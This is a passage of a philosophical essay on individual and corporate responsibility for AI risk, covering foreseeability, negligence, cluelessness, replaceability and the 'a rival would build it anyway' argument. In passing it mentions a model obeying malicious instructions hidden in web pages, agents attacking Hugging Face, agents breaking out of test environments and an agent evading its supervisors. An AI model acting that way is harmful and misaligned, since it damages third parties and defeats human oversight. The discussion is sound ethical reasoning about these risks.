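How much a person must know before a duty binds her depends on whether obligations follow the facts or the evidence. Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* discusses an "Objective View", on which what a person ought to do depends on how good her options actually are. Frank Jackson's medical case counts against it. A doctor can prescribe drug A, which will partly cure her patient, or B or C. One of those two would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She ought to prescribe A, although she knows that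 it isn't the best drug. Similarly, an engineer can have a duty to add a dull but dependable safeguard without knowing what would be best.

### Foreseeability, recklessness and negligence

An outcome is reasonably foreseeable if a sensible person in the agent's position would have recognised it as a real possibility. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, stress that the agent need not have foreseen it. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land. But if a machine kills a stranger whenever I take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, and I have never heard of the machine, I am not to blame for the stranger's death.

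Trusilo and Danks give the example of a battlefield assistant, demonstrated by Palantir, that used a tuned version of an open language model from EleutherAI. There is no evidence that EleutherAI designed the model for war. Trusilo and Danks nevertheless argue that developers of civilian AI can foresee military uses in general, and so bear some responsibility for them. Developers can reduce that responsibility by testing for such uses, watermarking the model's weights and monitoring for conflict-related applications. General foresight seems enough to require precautions of that size, but knowing that somebody will probably use a model in some war is much too vague to settle whether to publish it.

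A reckless person is aware of an unjustified risk and takes it anyway. Suppose a manager reads a test report showing that a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in web pages, then connects the model to a hospital network to meet a deadline. A negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The manager would be negligent if he had never thought to ask for the test. Air Canada was in a similar position when its chatbot gave a passenger incorrect information. The airline denied liability, but *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA, reports that it lost a case for negligent misrepresentation.

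Taking a known risk is not always reckless. A driver may justifiably exceed the speed limit to get an injured passenger to a hospital. The Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era?* (2022) suggests that someone who justifiably risks a bad outcome, without being negligent or reckless, may not be morally responsible for it. A hospital that chooses a diagnostic system carefully may therefore deserve no blame if the system happens to cause harm. The hospital must still check the system's results, since the risk may not remain justified.

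The American judge Learned Hand gave a rough test of negligence in a 1947 case about a barge. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss, then omitting the precaution is negligent when

> *B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a security test costs $50,000 and would catch a fault that could do $100 million of damage. If the chance of such a fault is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $100,000 and the company should run the test. It should also run the test if the chance is one in ten, so it has a duty to do so even if it can't tell which figure is right. Comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss is less useful when the loss is human extinction, or when nobody can estimate the probability of harm even roughly.

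Companies also know about many of the gaps in their knowledge. The Blog of the APA uses the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance, which we can map and test, and opaque ignorance, which covers what we can't yet imagine. Developers know that chatbots confidently make things up and that models do badly when the world differs from their training data, so they have a duty to anticipate such failures. Harms that nobody could have foreseen create other duties, such as fast repair, honest communication and fair compensation. Over time, fewer harms count as unforeseeable. Since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no developer that gives similar agents a hacking test can call such an attack unimaginable.

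### What AI experts owe as a profession

One argument for giving AI experts more responsibility than other people is that they understand the technology better than anyone else and influence it through their daily work. They should therefore avoid harmful side effects that they could foresee, even when the system works as intended and their manager hasn't asked them to look for them. The proponents' main example is a recommendation algorithm that programmers design to keep users on a site so that the company can sell advertising. By showing people more of what they already like, the algorithm may also give them the impression that everybody agrees with them, which is bad for democratic debate.

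The programmer who wrote a small part of the algorithm could hardly have foreseen its effects alone, because other people wrote the rest and investors and customers shaped the product. The argument is therefore about what the profession knows, including whatever its members could work out by sharing their knowledge. AI experts together probably could foresee such effects, so they have some responsibility to avoid them.

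Judging foreseeability by what the profession collectively knows helps when a programmer claims that she couldn't have foreseen a side effect. Outsiders usually lack the expertise to contradict her, but her colleagues can. However, this shared knowledge is partly hypothetical, because AI researchers work for rival companies that often forbid them to compare notes. Each researcher therefore knows less than the group would know if its members could talk freely.

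The proponents themselves worry that experts who are responsible for steering AI may conclude that they are entitled to choose its direction, though expertise in programming doesn't give them the right to decide which values a society should promote. They propose that experts should mainly explain how the technology works and point out possible side effects, and leave the decision to democratic debate. The proponents praise Twitter for commissioning and publishing a study of its own algorithm, which found that it amplified the political right more than the left. This approach limits experts' power less than it seems to, because whoever chooses which dangers to explain also influences the debate, but it is still much better than having experts decide in private.

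### Whether unpredictability removes the responsibility

Tollon (2022), in *Is AI a Problem for Forward Looking Moral Responsibility?*, considers the objection that AI is too unpredictable for anyone to be responsible for its future effects. A system that keeps learning after release, like Matthias's elevator, may escape its makers' control. By contrast, the scientists who built the first atomic bomb could estimate its destructive power, and people could have called off its use until they dropped it.

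Tollon has two replies. The first is that people choose whether to release a system they won't be able to control. They know that the lack of control is a risk, and they can respond by supervising the system or not releasing it. This reply is convincing when applied to developers. Unpredictability is a reason to doubt that a release will go well, so a developer can't also use it as an excuse for going ahead.

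The second reply is that people can assess what a technology means to a society without predicting all its consequences. Tollon takes this idea from Armin Grunwald, who studies technology assessment. Police who use predictive software, for example, send more officers to areas it rates "high-risk". Developers who ask what this means to the people living there may notice that heavier policing produces more recorded crime, which seems to confirm the software's prediction. They can check for this regularly, with help from social scientists.

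This is good advice, but it is still a way of foreseeing consequences. The developers use what they know about police and neighbourhoods to predict more arrests and more resentment. Tollon has shown that developers can often predict a system's social effects even when they can't predict its individual outputs.

### Lazar's technological horizon

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar considers how far ahead we can usefully predict the effects of AI. He defines a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that we can understand reasonably well from what we know now about AI and about the society that will use it. We need both kinds of knowledge. If we imagine a purely hypothetical machine, almost anything could follow, and we cannot influence its design except by stopping research altogether. If we also assume that any institution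 could change, we can say even less.

Within the horizon, Lazar asks which hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems entered today's institutions, rather than trying to predict how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents that carry out long tasks for their users will enter an economy dominated by a few large platforms, so they will tend to concentrate power further, though regulation or a different design could counteract this. The engineer's fear about hospitals also lies well within the horizon, since models already write code and hospitals already depend on networks.

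Some critics think this sort of anticipation is morally suspect because it lends credibility to companies' marketing, takes attention from people whom AI is harming now, and focuses on the worst outcomes at the expense of likelier ones. Lazar replies that a conditional claim about what would happen *if* a capability arrived can't plausibly add to hype, that nobody can know without evidence whether concern about one harm reduces concern about another, and that ethicists are free to study outcomes short of extinction. The first reply overlooks the possibility that people who hear a conditional often enough may start to believe the "if" part. The distraction objection remains popular, and *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs and assesses it at length.

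The other objections concern knowledge. Forecasters tend to infer a technology's effects from its design alone, as when they predicted that recommendation algorithms would trap everyone in "filter bubbles", and they are often wrong. Lazar accepts this criticism and offers his narrower question as the remedy.

Lazar suspects that even transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every part of society, is within the horizon. He argues that the companies now at the frontier will probably build it from systems similar to today's, while society's main institutions are still recognisable. The assumption about institutions is the weakest, because it may hold on the day such a system arrives but, by his own definition, wouldn't hold for long afterwards.

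### Jonas and the bad forecast

Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, was less willing to limit duty to the effects we can predict. When forecasts conflict and the stakes are very high, he gives more weight to the bad one, a rule he called the "heuristics of fear". Bertrand Guillaume explains in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019) that Jonas thought the effects of modern technology reach further than our ability to predict them, and that the worst outcomes are possible and some are irreversible. In Jonas's view, a person may gamble with his own property, but no generation may risk humanity's existence to make life better, since people can live without the improvement.

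Forecasts of disaster can support opposite actions. One person predicts that a powerful model will escape human control. Another predicts that, without it, millions will die of diseases it could have cured, or that a dictatorship will build it first. If every imaginable catastrophe counts, the rule forbids both building the model and not building it. Jonas can partly answer this objection because he gives priority to threats to humanity's existence, and most delayed cures don't pose one. The dictatorship case is harder for him because its model might threaten humanity too.

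Guillaume also finds the foundations of Jonas's argument weak. Jonas derives our duty to preserve humanity from a purpose he sees in living nature, and tries to do so without religion. Guillaume doubts that Jonas establishes the rational metaphysics this requires. But someone can accept the rule of caution for simpler reasons, such as concern for the people who would die.

It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a warning was mistaken. The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes Jonas as writing that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." He thought it unjust to mock alarmists later because things turned out well. Lazar gives the example of biased decision-making software, which has done less damage than its early critics might have led people to expect. He thinks this is because those critics exposed the problem in time. He may well be right,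 but anyone whose prophecy fails can say the same. Jonas's defence depends on the strength of the evidence that somebody acted on the warning and that the action worked.

Later writers have tried to keep the rule while limiting its scope. Read argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that the usual criticisms of precaution don't apply when the possible harm has no upper limit. Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that we should avoid the worst outcome only when we can't assign reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the gains we would forgo, and face unacceptable alternatives. He added that the threat must be realistic. Under Gardiner's version, the engineer may give extra weight to a colleague's warning about a dangerous capability, but she needn't do so for every disaster someone can describe.

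### Cluelessness

James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) raises a more general doubt about acting for the sake of the future. He imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Even trivial acts affect who meets whom and when they have children, and these effects go on spreading for as long as there are people. We can foresee only a tiny part of an act's effects. If the rightness of an act depends on all of them, we seem to have almost no idea which acts are right.

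Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), separates an easy version of the problem from a hard one. Let *N* be the foreseeable value of an act, compared with not doing it, and *F* the value of its distant effects. When we have no more reason to expect the distant effects to be good than bad, as with helping someone across a road,

> E(*N* + *F*) = *N* + E(*F*) = *N* + 0,

so we can decide on *N* alone. In the hard version we have real reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. Suppose the engineer publishes a method for finding security faults, which will prevent 10 units of harm over the next two years. It might also reassure companies so much that they release dangerous models sooner, or persuade governments to make testing compulsory. If reasonable estimates of *F* run from −1,000 to +1,000, the total lies anywhere between −990 and +1,010. The 10 units she is sure about don't settle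 the sign.

One reply, which Lenman favours, is that morality doesn't require us to maximise the total good. An engineer who knowingly leaves a fault in a hospital's software wrongs the hospital's patients, whatever happens in the year 2500. Another reply is to look for acts that are good on every reasonable estimate of their effects. Learning more and keeping decisions reversible may qualify, although even these can give a careless rival time to catch up. Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that we can foresee the long-run direction of a few acts, above all those that prevent extinction. This reply also assumes that a future with people in it is better than one without, which most readers will accept more readily than any prediction about the year 2500.

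An AI risk is specific enough to escape cluelessness if someone can name a capability, a route from it to the people it would harm, and a measure that would make the harm less likely. Attacks on hospital networks, AI agents that break out of a test environment, biased tenant screening and false advice from chatbots all qualify. Extinction through loss of control partly qualifies. Nobody can describe the whole route, but an agent that evades its supervisors is a recognisable early step that developers can test for. The claim that a two-year delay would give humanity wiser values in a thousand years does not qualify, and it gives nobody a duty to act today.

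### When to inquire and when to stop

A driver who reverses her car without looking can't excuse herself by saying that she didn't know a child was there. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, uses a reversing car to illustrate what Gideon Rosen calls "procedural epistemic obligations", duties to take steps to learn what might affect whether an act is permissible. These duties derive from other duties. The driver must look because she must not run people over. Jonas went further in *Technology and Responsibility*, arguing that we have a duty to seek knowledge in proportion to the power of our actions. By that standard, a company training a frontier model must find out far more than a driver does.

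Duties to inform oneself before acting are harder to explain if a person's duties depend on her own beliefs. If a driver sincerely believes that the road is clear, it is hard to say which duty she breaches by not looking. *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* (Smith 2014) raises this problem for duty-based theories. In response, *The Problem of Ignorance* (Lee-Stronach 2020) argues that such theories can use decision theory's measure of the value of information.

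The engineer can use a simple version of that measure to decide whether to test a model before release. Suppose releasing the model is worth 10 if it is safe and −200 if it has a certain fault, while holding it back is worth 0. If the chance of the fault is 2%, release is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8 on average. A perfect test would let the company release the model only when it is safe, which is worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 on average. The test is therefore worth 9.8 − 5.8 = 4, and the company should run it if it costs less than that, including the cost of delay.

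The engineer can use the same sum to decide when to stop testing. Once earlier tests have brought the chance of the fault down to 0.1%, another perfect test is worth only 0.2. It would be worth nothing if no result could change the decision. Real tests are imperfect, and the figures are guesses, so she can't calculate her duty exactly. But she can ask what she would do differently if the next test failed. If the answer is "nothing", she should stop testing and either act or leave the matter alone.

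Smith observes that people often can and should postpone a decision until they have better information. An AI company might hold its model back while it studies the risks, or sell the model in the meantime, but only holding it back postpones the risky decision. A company can also study a danger indefinitely to avoid acting on it, so it should say in advance what result would be enough for it to act.

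Some people fail to inquire because the question never occurs to them. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two views of whether they are culpable. On volitionism, they are culpable only if they were aware that they should inform themselves better. On attributionism, they are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. On either view, a manager who cancels a test because he fears the result is culpable, while an overworked junior engineer may not be.

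### How well researchers foresee effects

How much we can expect researchers to foresee is partly an empirical question. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of 300 statements. The statements covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other things, and varied in how specific and how certain they were. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all of that year's papers. NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021.

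These analyses show what researchers mention when a conference requires them to write a statement, but not whether the researchers were right, since nobody compared the statements with what later happened. A vague statement may also come from an author who was short of time.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, about half subject experts and half "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, to forecast technological progress and various catastrophes. Its 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored the questions that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Participants' accuracy on these short-term questions did not show whose forecasts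 about extinction to trust.

Predicting a capability is easier than predicting how people will use it, so these results don't suggest that researchers are good at the latter. A developer surprised by the speed of progress in 2023 could fairly say that most experts were surprised too. That excuse is weaker today because the developer knows that experts have tended to expect capabilities too late. It should therefore have its safeguards ready earlier than its own forecast suggests.

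Published research on the most extreme risks gives developers less guidance. In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found a fragmented literature with many bold but unsubstantiated claims, including speculative calculations of when AI would pass a catastrophic tipping point. Their narrative review depends on their own reading of the papers, and they finished it before the incidents of summer 2026. Weak arguments for a danger also don't show that the danger is small. But a company that wants to know which safeguard to build by March will learn more from testing its own agents than from calculations of when a catastrophe will come.

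## Whether one person's or one company's act changes the outcome

Suppose the engineer knows enough about the danger to act on it and can refuse her next assignment without serious hardship. She refuses, and her manager gives the work to a colleague. If the model turns out the same, it is hard to see what her refusal achieved, and many people would say she had no duty to refuse.

### The no-difference objection

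The best-known defence of this view is about climate change. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) asks whether he may drive a fuel-hungry car for fun on a Sunday afternoon. People cause global warming together, but no flood or drought would be any milder if he stayed at home. He examines the moral principles that might forbid the drive and concludes that none shows that individuals must cut their own emissions. He allows that it may be morally better not to waste petrol. He also thinks people should press their governments to act, so even on his view, someone whose own emissions change nothing may still have another duty.

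Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. He agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, since someone else would always take the job. Most of us wouldn't accept this excuse from them, but anyone who judges acts only by their results will find it hard to say what is wrong with it.

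Glover separates this excuse from the complaint that one's contribution is only a drop in the ocean. If I can save one person from starving, the millions I can't save don't make that life less important. But some contributions are tiny, and Glover thinks their importance depends on how they add up. In an election, one vote either decides the result or changes nothing. In a power shortage, someone who leaves a heater on may prolong everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody notices. But the more people do it, the longer the blackout lasts.

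For the second kind of case, Glover proposes that each person is responsible for a fraction of the harm. He imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so the bandits leave well fed and sure that they have harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before.

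An engineer can be in either position. If her work brings a dangerous model's release forward by a day, it adds a little to the harm, as the heater does. If she hopes to stop the release by refusing to work, she is more like a voter, and needs to know how likely her refusal is to stop it.

### The chance of being pivotal

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that an act can be wrong because of its results even if it will almost certainly change nothing. His example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens the farm raises and kills, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know whether she is that one has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 deaths, which is one death on average. An act is pivotal if the collective result would have been different without it, so

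> expected effect = (chance that the act is pivotal) × (size of the effect if it is).

Here is an invented example. An AI company has 1,000 employees and will cancel a project if 400 of them refuse to work on it. Cancelling it would lower the risk of a disaster that kills a million people by one percentage point, which would save 10,000 lives on average. The engineer's refusal is pivotal only if exactly 399 of the other 999 employees refuse. If every number of other refusers from 0 to 999 is equally likely, the chance of that is 1/1,000, and her refusal saves

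> 1/1,000 × 10,000 = 10 lives

on average. On the invented weighting used earlier for Scheffler's compromise, she could keep her career unless giving it up would save more than five lives. Ten is enough to require her to refuse, even though she would almost certainly lose her job for nothing.

Now suppose she knows that about 50 colleagues will refuse and that nobody else is considering it. Her refusal would bring the total to about 51 and save no lives. It would also save none if she knew that 600 colleagues were going to refuse, because the company would cancel the project whether or not she joined them.

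Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that real cases are usually more like the one with 50 refusals. He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. One more sale could trigger 5,000 more shirts, but only if it is sale number 18,001. Given Richard's sales record, the chance of this is far below 1 in 5,000, so buying a shirt has almost no expected effect on how many he prints. Budolfson thinks supermarkets and wholesalers have similar buffers, because some meat always goes unsold.

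An AI company has buffers too. Its managers can move people from other projects, hire contractors or let the deadline slip by a week. They may be able to lose dozens of engineers before they consider cancelling a project.

Kagan's formula survives this criticism, but we can't assume that one person among *n* has a 1/*n* chance of being pivotal. As Budolfson says, the chance depends much more on how far the group is from the threshold than on how large it is. This can also raise the chance above 1/*n*. If each of the engineer's 999 colleagues independently has a 38% chance of refusing, the chance that exactly 399 refuse is about 1.2%, and her own refusal saves more than 100 lives on average.

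The figure of ten lives therefore came from her ignorance of what her colleagues would do. After a few conversations, she might reasonably change it to zero or 100. So she has a strong reason to ask around before she gives up her job, and asking is plausibly a duty even when refusing isn't.

Her refusal might also persuade other people. Glover calls a process in which each act encourages more of the same a spiral, and gives the example of a small party whose votes convince others that it could win. But if each refusal persuades half a person on average, the engineer's refusal eventually adds only one more, which is no help when the company is 350 refusers short. She would need to start a chain in which nearly every refuser persuades another. A famous researcher might do that, but most employees probably couldn't.

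### Helping without being pivotal

In some cases there may be no pivotal act. Derek Parfit imagined 10,000 people who each have a pint of water, and 10,000 others suffering from thirst in a desert. If everyone with water pours it into a cart, the thirsty people will get a pint each. One person's pint gives each of them one extra drop, which is too little to feel. Kagan argues that such cases contain a hidden threshold, where one more drop makes a noticeable difference to somebody. Julia Nefsky doubts that every case has one, and thinks there is a reason to give the water whether or not it does.

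Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, says that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it, but that superfluous contributions don't help. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out Nefsky's conditions for helping. When the person acts, it must be possible that the result will fail to occur partly because too few people contribute, and also possible that it will occur partly because enough people do. Asker gives the example of passengers bailing out a sinking ship. If infallible pumps will start just before it is too late, the passengers' bailing may cause the ship to stay afloat, but it is unnecessary. Without the pumps, each bucketful could help, even if none of them alone determined whether the ship sank.

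Much of the safety work at an AI company seems to depend on many small contributions. Suppose hundreds of employees report odd behaviour by a model. Any one report might not change what the company concludes, but the company would miss the pattern if everybody left the reporting to others. Nefsky's account explains why an employee should send in her report without first working out the chance that it is decisive.

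The engineer who knows that only 50 people will refuse also knows that the project will go ahead, so on both Nefsky's account and Kagan's, refusing can't help to stop it. The accounts differ when the outcome is still open but the chance of being pivotal is tiny or zero. Nefsky still finds a reason to act in that case, but her conditions don't specify how strong it is. Asker argues that the account fails by Nefsky's own standards, one of which is that the reason must outweigh minor inconvenience. A weak reason is enough to require someone to fill in a two-minute report, but hardly enough to require them to resign.

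### Replaceability

If an engineer resigns, the company may hire someone else to do the same work. Replaceability is the degree to which this would happen. It can make resigning useless or even harmful.

Another invented example shows how. The engineer's work makes the model more capable and so more dangerous, but she is careful. If she leaves and her post stays empty, the risk of disaster falls by 0.010 percentage points. If a less careful person takes her place, it rises by 0.002 points. Where *q* is the chance that the company replaces her, the expected change in risk is

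> (1 − *q*) × (−0.010) + *q* × 0.002 = −0.010 + 0.012*q*.

Leaving lowers the risk only when *q*, the chance that the company replaces her, is below 5/6. If that chance is one in two, leaving lowers the risk by 0.004 percentage points, which saves 40 lives on average if the disaster would kill a million people. If the company is certain to replace her, leaving adds 20 deaths on average.

The cut-off depends on how careful she is compared with her replacement. If a replacement would raise the risk by 0.010 points instead of 0.002, she should stay whenever the chance of replacement is above one in two. If the replacement would be just as careful as she is, leaving can't raise the risk. Most people think they are more careful than their replacement would be, so she could ask a former colleague to estimate the difference and to name something she did that a replacement would probably not have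 done.

The chance of replacement also varies between jobs. When a researcher resigns from an AI company, the company often hires her replacement from a competitor, which then has a post to fill. If both companies are equally dangerous, her resignation may still leave the industry one researcher short. The resignation of someone with a more common skill will have less effect, because the company can hire a replacement from outside AI.

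Even if a replacement is certain, resigning has side effects. Glover's scientist could do useful research instead, while the person who takes the weapons job might never have done any. If he refuses on principle, he may make the work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considers the scientist taking the job and secretly working as slowly as he can, but the constant deception could make him less honest in the rest of his life. Glover admits that side effects won't always settle the matter, for instance when the scientist is obscure, has a large family to feed and can't find other work.

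### "A rival would build it anyway"

AI companies can make the same argument about themselves. They may agree that it would be safer for nobody to build much more powerful AI, but say that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build it instead. This would explain why the AI labs are building something they say might destroy the world, which is the question in the subtitle of *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026).

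There is an important difference between this argument and the scientist's. The weapons laboratory has one vacancy, so by taking the job he keeps the other applicant out. A company that builds a powerful model doesn't prevent its rival from building one too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the careful company's model has a 4% chance of causing a disaster and the rival's has a 6% chance. If only one of them will ever exist, we should prefer the careful company's. If both will exist and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

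> 1 − (0.96 × 0.94) = 9.8%,

which is worse than the 6% from the rival alone. The careful company must therefore also show that its work makes the rival's model safer or less likely to exist, or protects people against it. It might develop safety methods that the rival copies, for example, or persuade a government to regulate them both.

The argument also depends on four facts about the industry. A rival must exist that would build a similar system if the company stopped, and it must be about as fast as the company. The company must be more careful than the rival and remain so, and its own work must not speed up the race.

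There is good evidence that real rivals exist. Thompson reports that senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", and none of these companies could end frontier development by withdrawing alone. It is less clear that the rivals would continue if all were asked to stop together. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for a global pause, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he supports plans to slow down. But Thompson observes that most people who sign such statements go back to building more powerful AI, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would do. A company that relies on the argument could at least publicly ask its rivals whether they would stop if it did.

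The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first showed its reasoning model o1, and R1 roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. If a rival is four months behind, a company that stops gains the world very little time. But DeepSeek was following a company that had already shown that this kind of model worked, so we can't infer from its speed how fast it would have been if OpenAI had stopped a year earlier. A short delay may also be worth more than it used to be. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that AI systems' ability to improve themselves was arriving faster than the company had expected. If so, more could happen in four months, and safety researchers would have more use for the extra time.

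Companies seem to differ in how careful they are. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI got a C and DeepSeek an F. Anthropic justifies building AI by saying it can be trusted to do so, and a C+ is weak support for that claim. The grades relied partly on what the companies chose to disclose, so they may reflect openness as well as care.

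It is harder to show that greater care lasts. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety and later accused both companies, though he is only one witness. In February 2026, Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause, so that it would no longer have to stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That change is reasonable if the rival argument is sound, because stopping would then give the lead to someone worse. But it also makes the company's caution depend on what less cautious companies do, and the more it depends on them, the less it matters which company is first.

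The evidence on acceleration mostly counts against the companies. When DeepSeek released R1, Altman called the competition invigorating and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This suggests that a strong new model prompts rivals to hurry, though one remark on social media doesn't prove that the company cut any safety tests, and OpenAI might have released the models early anyway to please its investors. In 2021, a group who had left OpenAI, partly out of concern for safety, founded Anthropic and so added another company to the race, whatever good they have done since.

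This evidence supports a fairly narrow version of the argument. A company may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but that doesn't justify going as fast as it can. If it is building AI to be the careful company among several, it doesn't need to release a model far ahead of everyone else's, and it ought to use a good part of any lead to work on safety. The argument is also somewhat circular when every company uses it. Each is right that the others would continue, but only because the others reason the same way.

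### Complicity and integrity

All of this assumes that an act matters only because of what it changes, which some philosophers deny.

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that someone who intentionally does her part in a joint project is an author of what the group does together, even if the group didn't need her. One of his examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which each member of a bomber crew could truthfully say that the city would have burned without him.

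This applies better to bomber crews, who meant to destroy the city, than to most AI employees. The engineer and her colleagues mean to build a useful product, though they fear that it will hurt people. She may still share responsibility for taking that risk if she knows about it and the group has chosen to accept it. If somebody misuses the model to attack a hospital, her part in the attack is much less direct.

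Nefsky (2023) argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that participation alone can't explain why people should contribute to a good cause. If my pint of water is useless to the thirsty, it is odd to say that I am doing my part to help them by giving it. If giving it counts only because it expresses concern, I could keep the water and hold up a banner instead. She also criticises a simpler view, on which anyone who adds to the relevant total is a participant. She imagines two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by puts in five dollars and another puts in ten, which together buy three bars. A third has only a quarter, which can't buy any more food however the others spend their money. On the simpler view he has a moral reason to put it in, which is hard to believe.

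However, Nefsky treats taking part in a harm that is already certain as a separate problem. She says that if a thousand torturers each turn a dial by an imperceptible amount, even the last seems to have some reason not to turn it, although the victims' pain is already inevitable. Katz argues that a consumer's purchase can causally contribute to a company's wrongdoing without making a difference to it, and that this is enough for complicity. If either is right, the engineer has a reason not to train a dangerous model even if her employer can replace her the same afternoon. But that reason concerns her own part in the harm, and it may be weaker than the reason she would have if refusing would save somebody.

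Bernard Williams was more concerned with what such choices do to the person who makes them. In one of his examples, George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job in weapons research that will go to someone with fewer scruples if he turns it down. In another, a traveller in South America finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to free nineteen if he shoots one himself. Williams thought it wasn't obvious that the traveller should accept, as a strict consequentialist would think it was, but he did not say that the traveller must refuse. He argued that a person's sense of what he can and can't do is part of his moral outlook, and that he loses his integrity if he treats his horror at the act as just another unpleasant feeling to count among the consequences.

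Glover is not persuaded by this appeal to integrity. A man who feels disgust at medical experiments on animals may think about the people they help and decide that his first reaction was too strong, without losing his integrity. Moral feelings are also hard to tell apart from habit, as when an atheist with a religious upbringing feels guilty for staying in bed on a Sunday. And if the traveller protects his integrity by refusing to kill, nineteen more people die. Glover thinks we can admire the character of someone who says "I just can't do it" and still believe that he made the wrong choice.

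His reply is most convincing when the numbers are clear, as they are for the nineteen captives, but the engineer's numbers are unclear. Her estimate of whether leaving would save 40 lives or lead to 20 more deaths depends on how likely the company is to replace her and how much more careful she is than a replacement would be, and she is guessing at both. When she can't tell whether resigning would raise or lower the risk, her unwillingness to build the thing is a respectable reason to leave.

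## Who must act when no one can do it alone

Leaving may end the engineer's own part in the project, but it won't protect the hospital. The danger would probably shrink if several hundred of her colleagues refused to work on the model, or if every AI company slowed down at the same time. No engineer or company can reduce the danger that way alone, so it isn't obvious that anyone in particular has a duty to act.

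### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that citizens struggle to find one who is answerable for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in the 1990s. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programmers had made mistakes in the software, designers had left out hardware locks that might have caught them, and the manufacturer was slow to believe the first reports.

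Thompson and Nissenbaum were mostly asking whom to hold to account afterwards. Before anything has gone wrong, the difficulty is that people slide from one kind of "ought" to another:

> We ought to do X. Therefore each of us ought to do her part of X.

*Joint Moral Duties* (Schwenkenbecher, 2014) describes a real rescue filmed in 2011. A motorcyclist lay trapped under a burning car. A few passers-by tried to lift the car and failed, and then eight lifted it together. Suppose all eight were needed, and seven had walked on. The eighth would have achieved nothing by trying to lift the car, and would have done better to call an ambulance. So it seems that she ought to help lift only if enough others will. But if everyone has only this conditional duty, all eight can stand still without doing wrong, because the condition isn't met for any of them.

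AI companies are in much the same position when each says it would slow down if the others did. Philosophers have proposed several explanations of what has gone wrong when no one acts.

### Groups with no way of deciding

In a 1970 paper, Virginia Held imagined strangers watching one person beat another to death. Any two of them could very probably have stopped the attacker without serious injury. She thought we would hold the strangers morally responsible as a group, although they had no leader.

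Held added the condition that the right action must be obvious to any reasonable person. Sometimes it isn't, as when bystanders disagree about how to free a man from a collapsed building. The group may then be responsible instead for not organising itself so that it could choose a method. AI is more like this case, because people who agree that there is a danger disagree about whether to add safeguards, slow down or stop. On Held's view, they could be answerable for having no way to decide, even if nobody could blame them for not picking the right answer.

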